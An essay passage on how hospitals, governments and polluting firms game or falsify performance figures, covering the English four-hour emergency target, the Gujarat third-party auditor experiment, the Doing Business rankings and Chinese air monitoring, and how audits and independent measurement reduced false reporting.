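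*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) examines the four-hour emergency target more closely. Many patients left the department just before the limit, so the researchers estimated how long they would otherwise have waited. The target shortened these patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their deaths by 14%. It also led doctors to admit more patients to a ward, which ended the measured wait but cost money. The researchers attribute the lower death rate to faster treatment rather than the extra admissions, though their evidence for that is less direct.

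Deaths are a useful check because hospitals can't easily disguise them. If the improvement in waiting times had been mainly false reporting, the death rate wouldn't have fallen. A national average can easily hide harm to a small group, such as the Bristol patients who lost their sight. But on the evidence from England, the four-hour target probably saved lives despite the gaming, and abolishing it because some trusts cheated would have been a mistake.

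There is no comparable evidence that *Doing Business* improved economies on balance. Researchers can count legal reforms fairly easily, but it is much harder to establish what would have happened to investment and employment without the ranking.

### Audits that reduced false reporting

A more direct remedy is to make false reports harder to produce. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the state regulator could punish plants that exceeded the limits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so auditors risked losing work if they reported high pollution. Under this system, they reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true level was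 well above it.

For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers changed the arrangement in several ways:

- The regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent staff returned to some plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

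Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution. The legal limits and penalties were the same for both halves of the experiment, so more honest measurement alone changed behaviour. Because the experiment introduced the first three changes together, it can't show which mattered most.

Bevan and Hood recommend a similar element of surprise for hospitals. If managers don't know which week or which figure inspectors will examine, they can't prepare only for that, and the easiest way to score well is to perform well throughout. The drawback is that people have less guidance about what to improve when they can't predict the target.

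In 2016, China's central government took national monitoring stations out of local control to address the weakness that the Xi'an case exposed. The World Bank's replacement for *Doing Business*, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024. It surveys firms about their actual experience as well as asking experts about the rules, which makes it harder for governments to raise their scores by changing rules only on paper. It also publishes detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores, which makes it harder for the Bank's own staff to alter a result unnoticed.

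### Differences other than the stakes

Low stakes are one reason households didn't falsify their figures, but the household comparisons also differ from the official rankings in who produces the number, who can see it, and how easily someone can change it.

| Case | Who produced the number | Whom it identified publicly | Cheapest way to move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household energy and water | Utility or researchers, from meters | Nobody | Use a little less |
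| Chinese air before automation | City governments | The city | Change a reading |
| Chinese air after automation | Automatic stations | The city | Clean or filter the air at the monitor |
| English hospitals | The hospitals | The hospital | Reclassify or delay patients, or edit records |
| *Doing Business* | World Bank staff, from experts' answers | The country | Change rules on paper in the cities measured |

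The utility read the meter, so a household that wanted to look good could do little except use less electricity or water. Switching from electric to gas heating would lower the electricity figure without saving energy, but few people would replace a heating system just to look better in a letter.

Who produces the number can matter even when the stakes stay the same, as in Gujarat. But formal independence from the people being ranked isn't enough. The World Bank was formally independent of the governments in its index, but it wanted money and support from some of them. The utilities had less to gain from making a particular household look efficient.

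The effect of naming is harder to isolate. Each household saw its own figure in private, next to an anonymous average, whereas newspapers printed hospitals' star ratings. *Naming and Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales, which also had waiting-time targets but didn't publish hospital ratings. Waits fell more in England, but English managers also faced a greater risk of dismissal, so the comparison can't separate the effect of public embarrassment from that of the threat to their jobs.

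The difficulty of improving a reported figure affects honest organisations too. A hospital that never edits a record may still shorten waits for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments, if that is easier than hiring another doctor. Audits would confirm that its figures are correct, so detecting the harm would require measuring what happens to the patients whose follow-ups were postponed.
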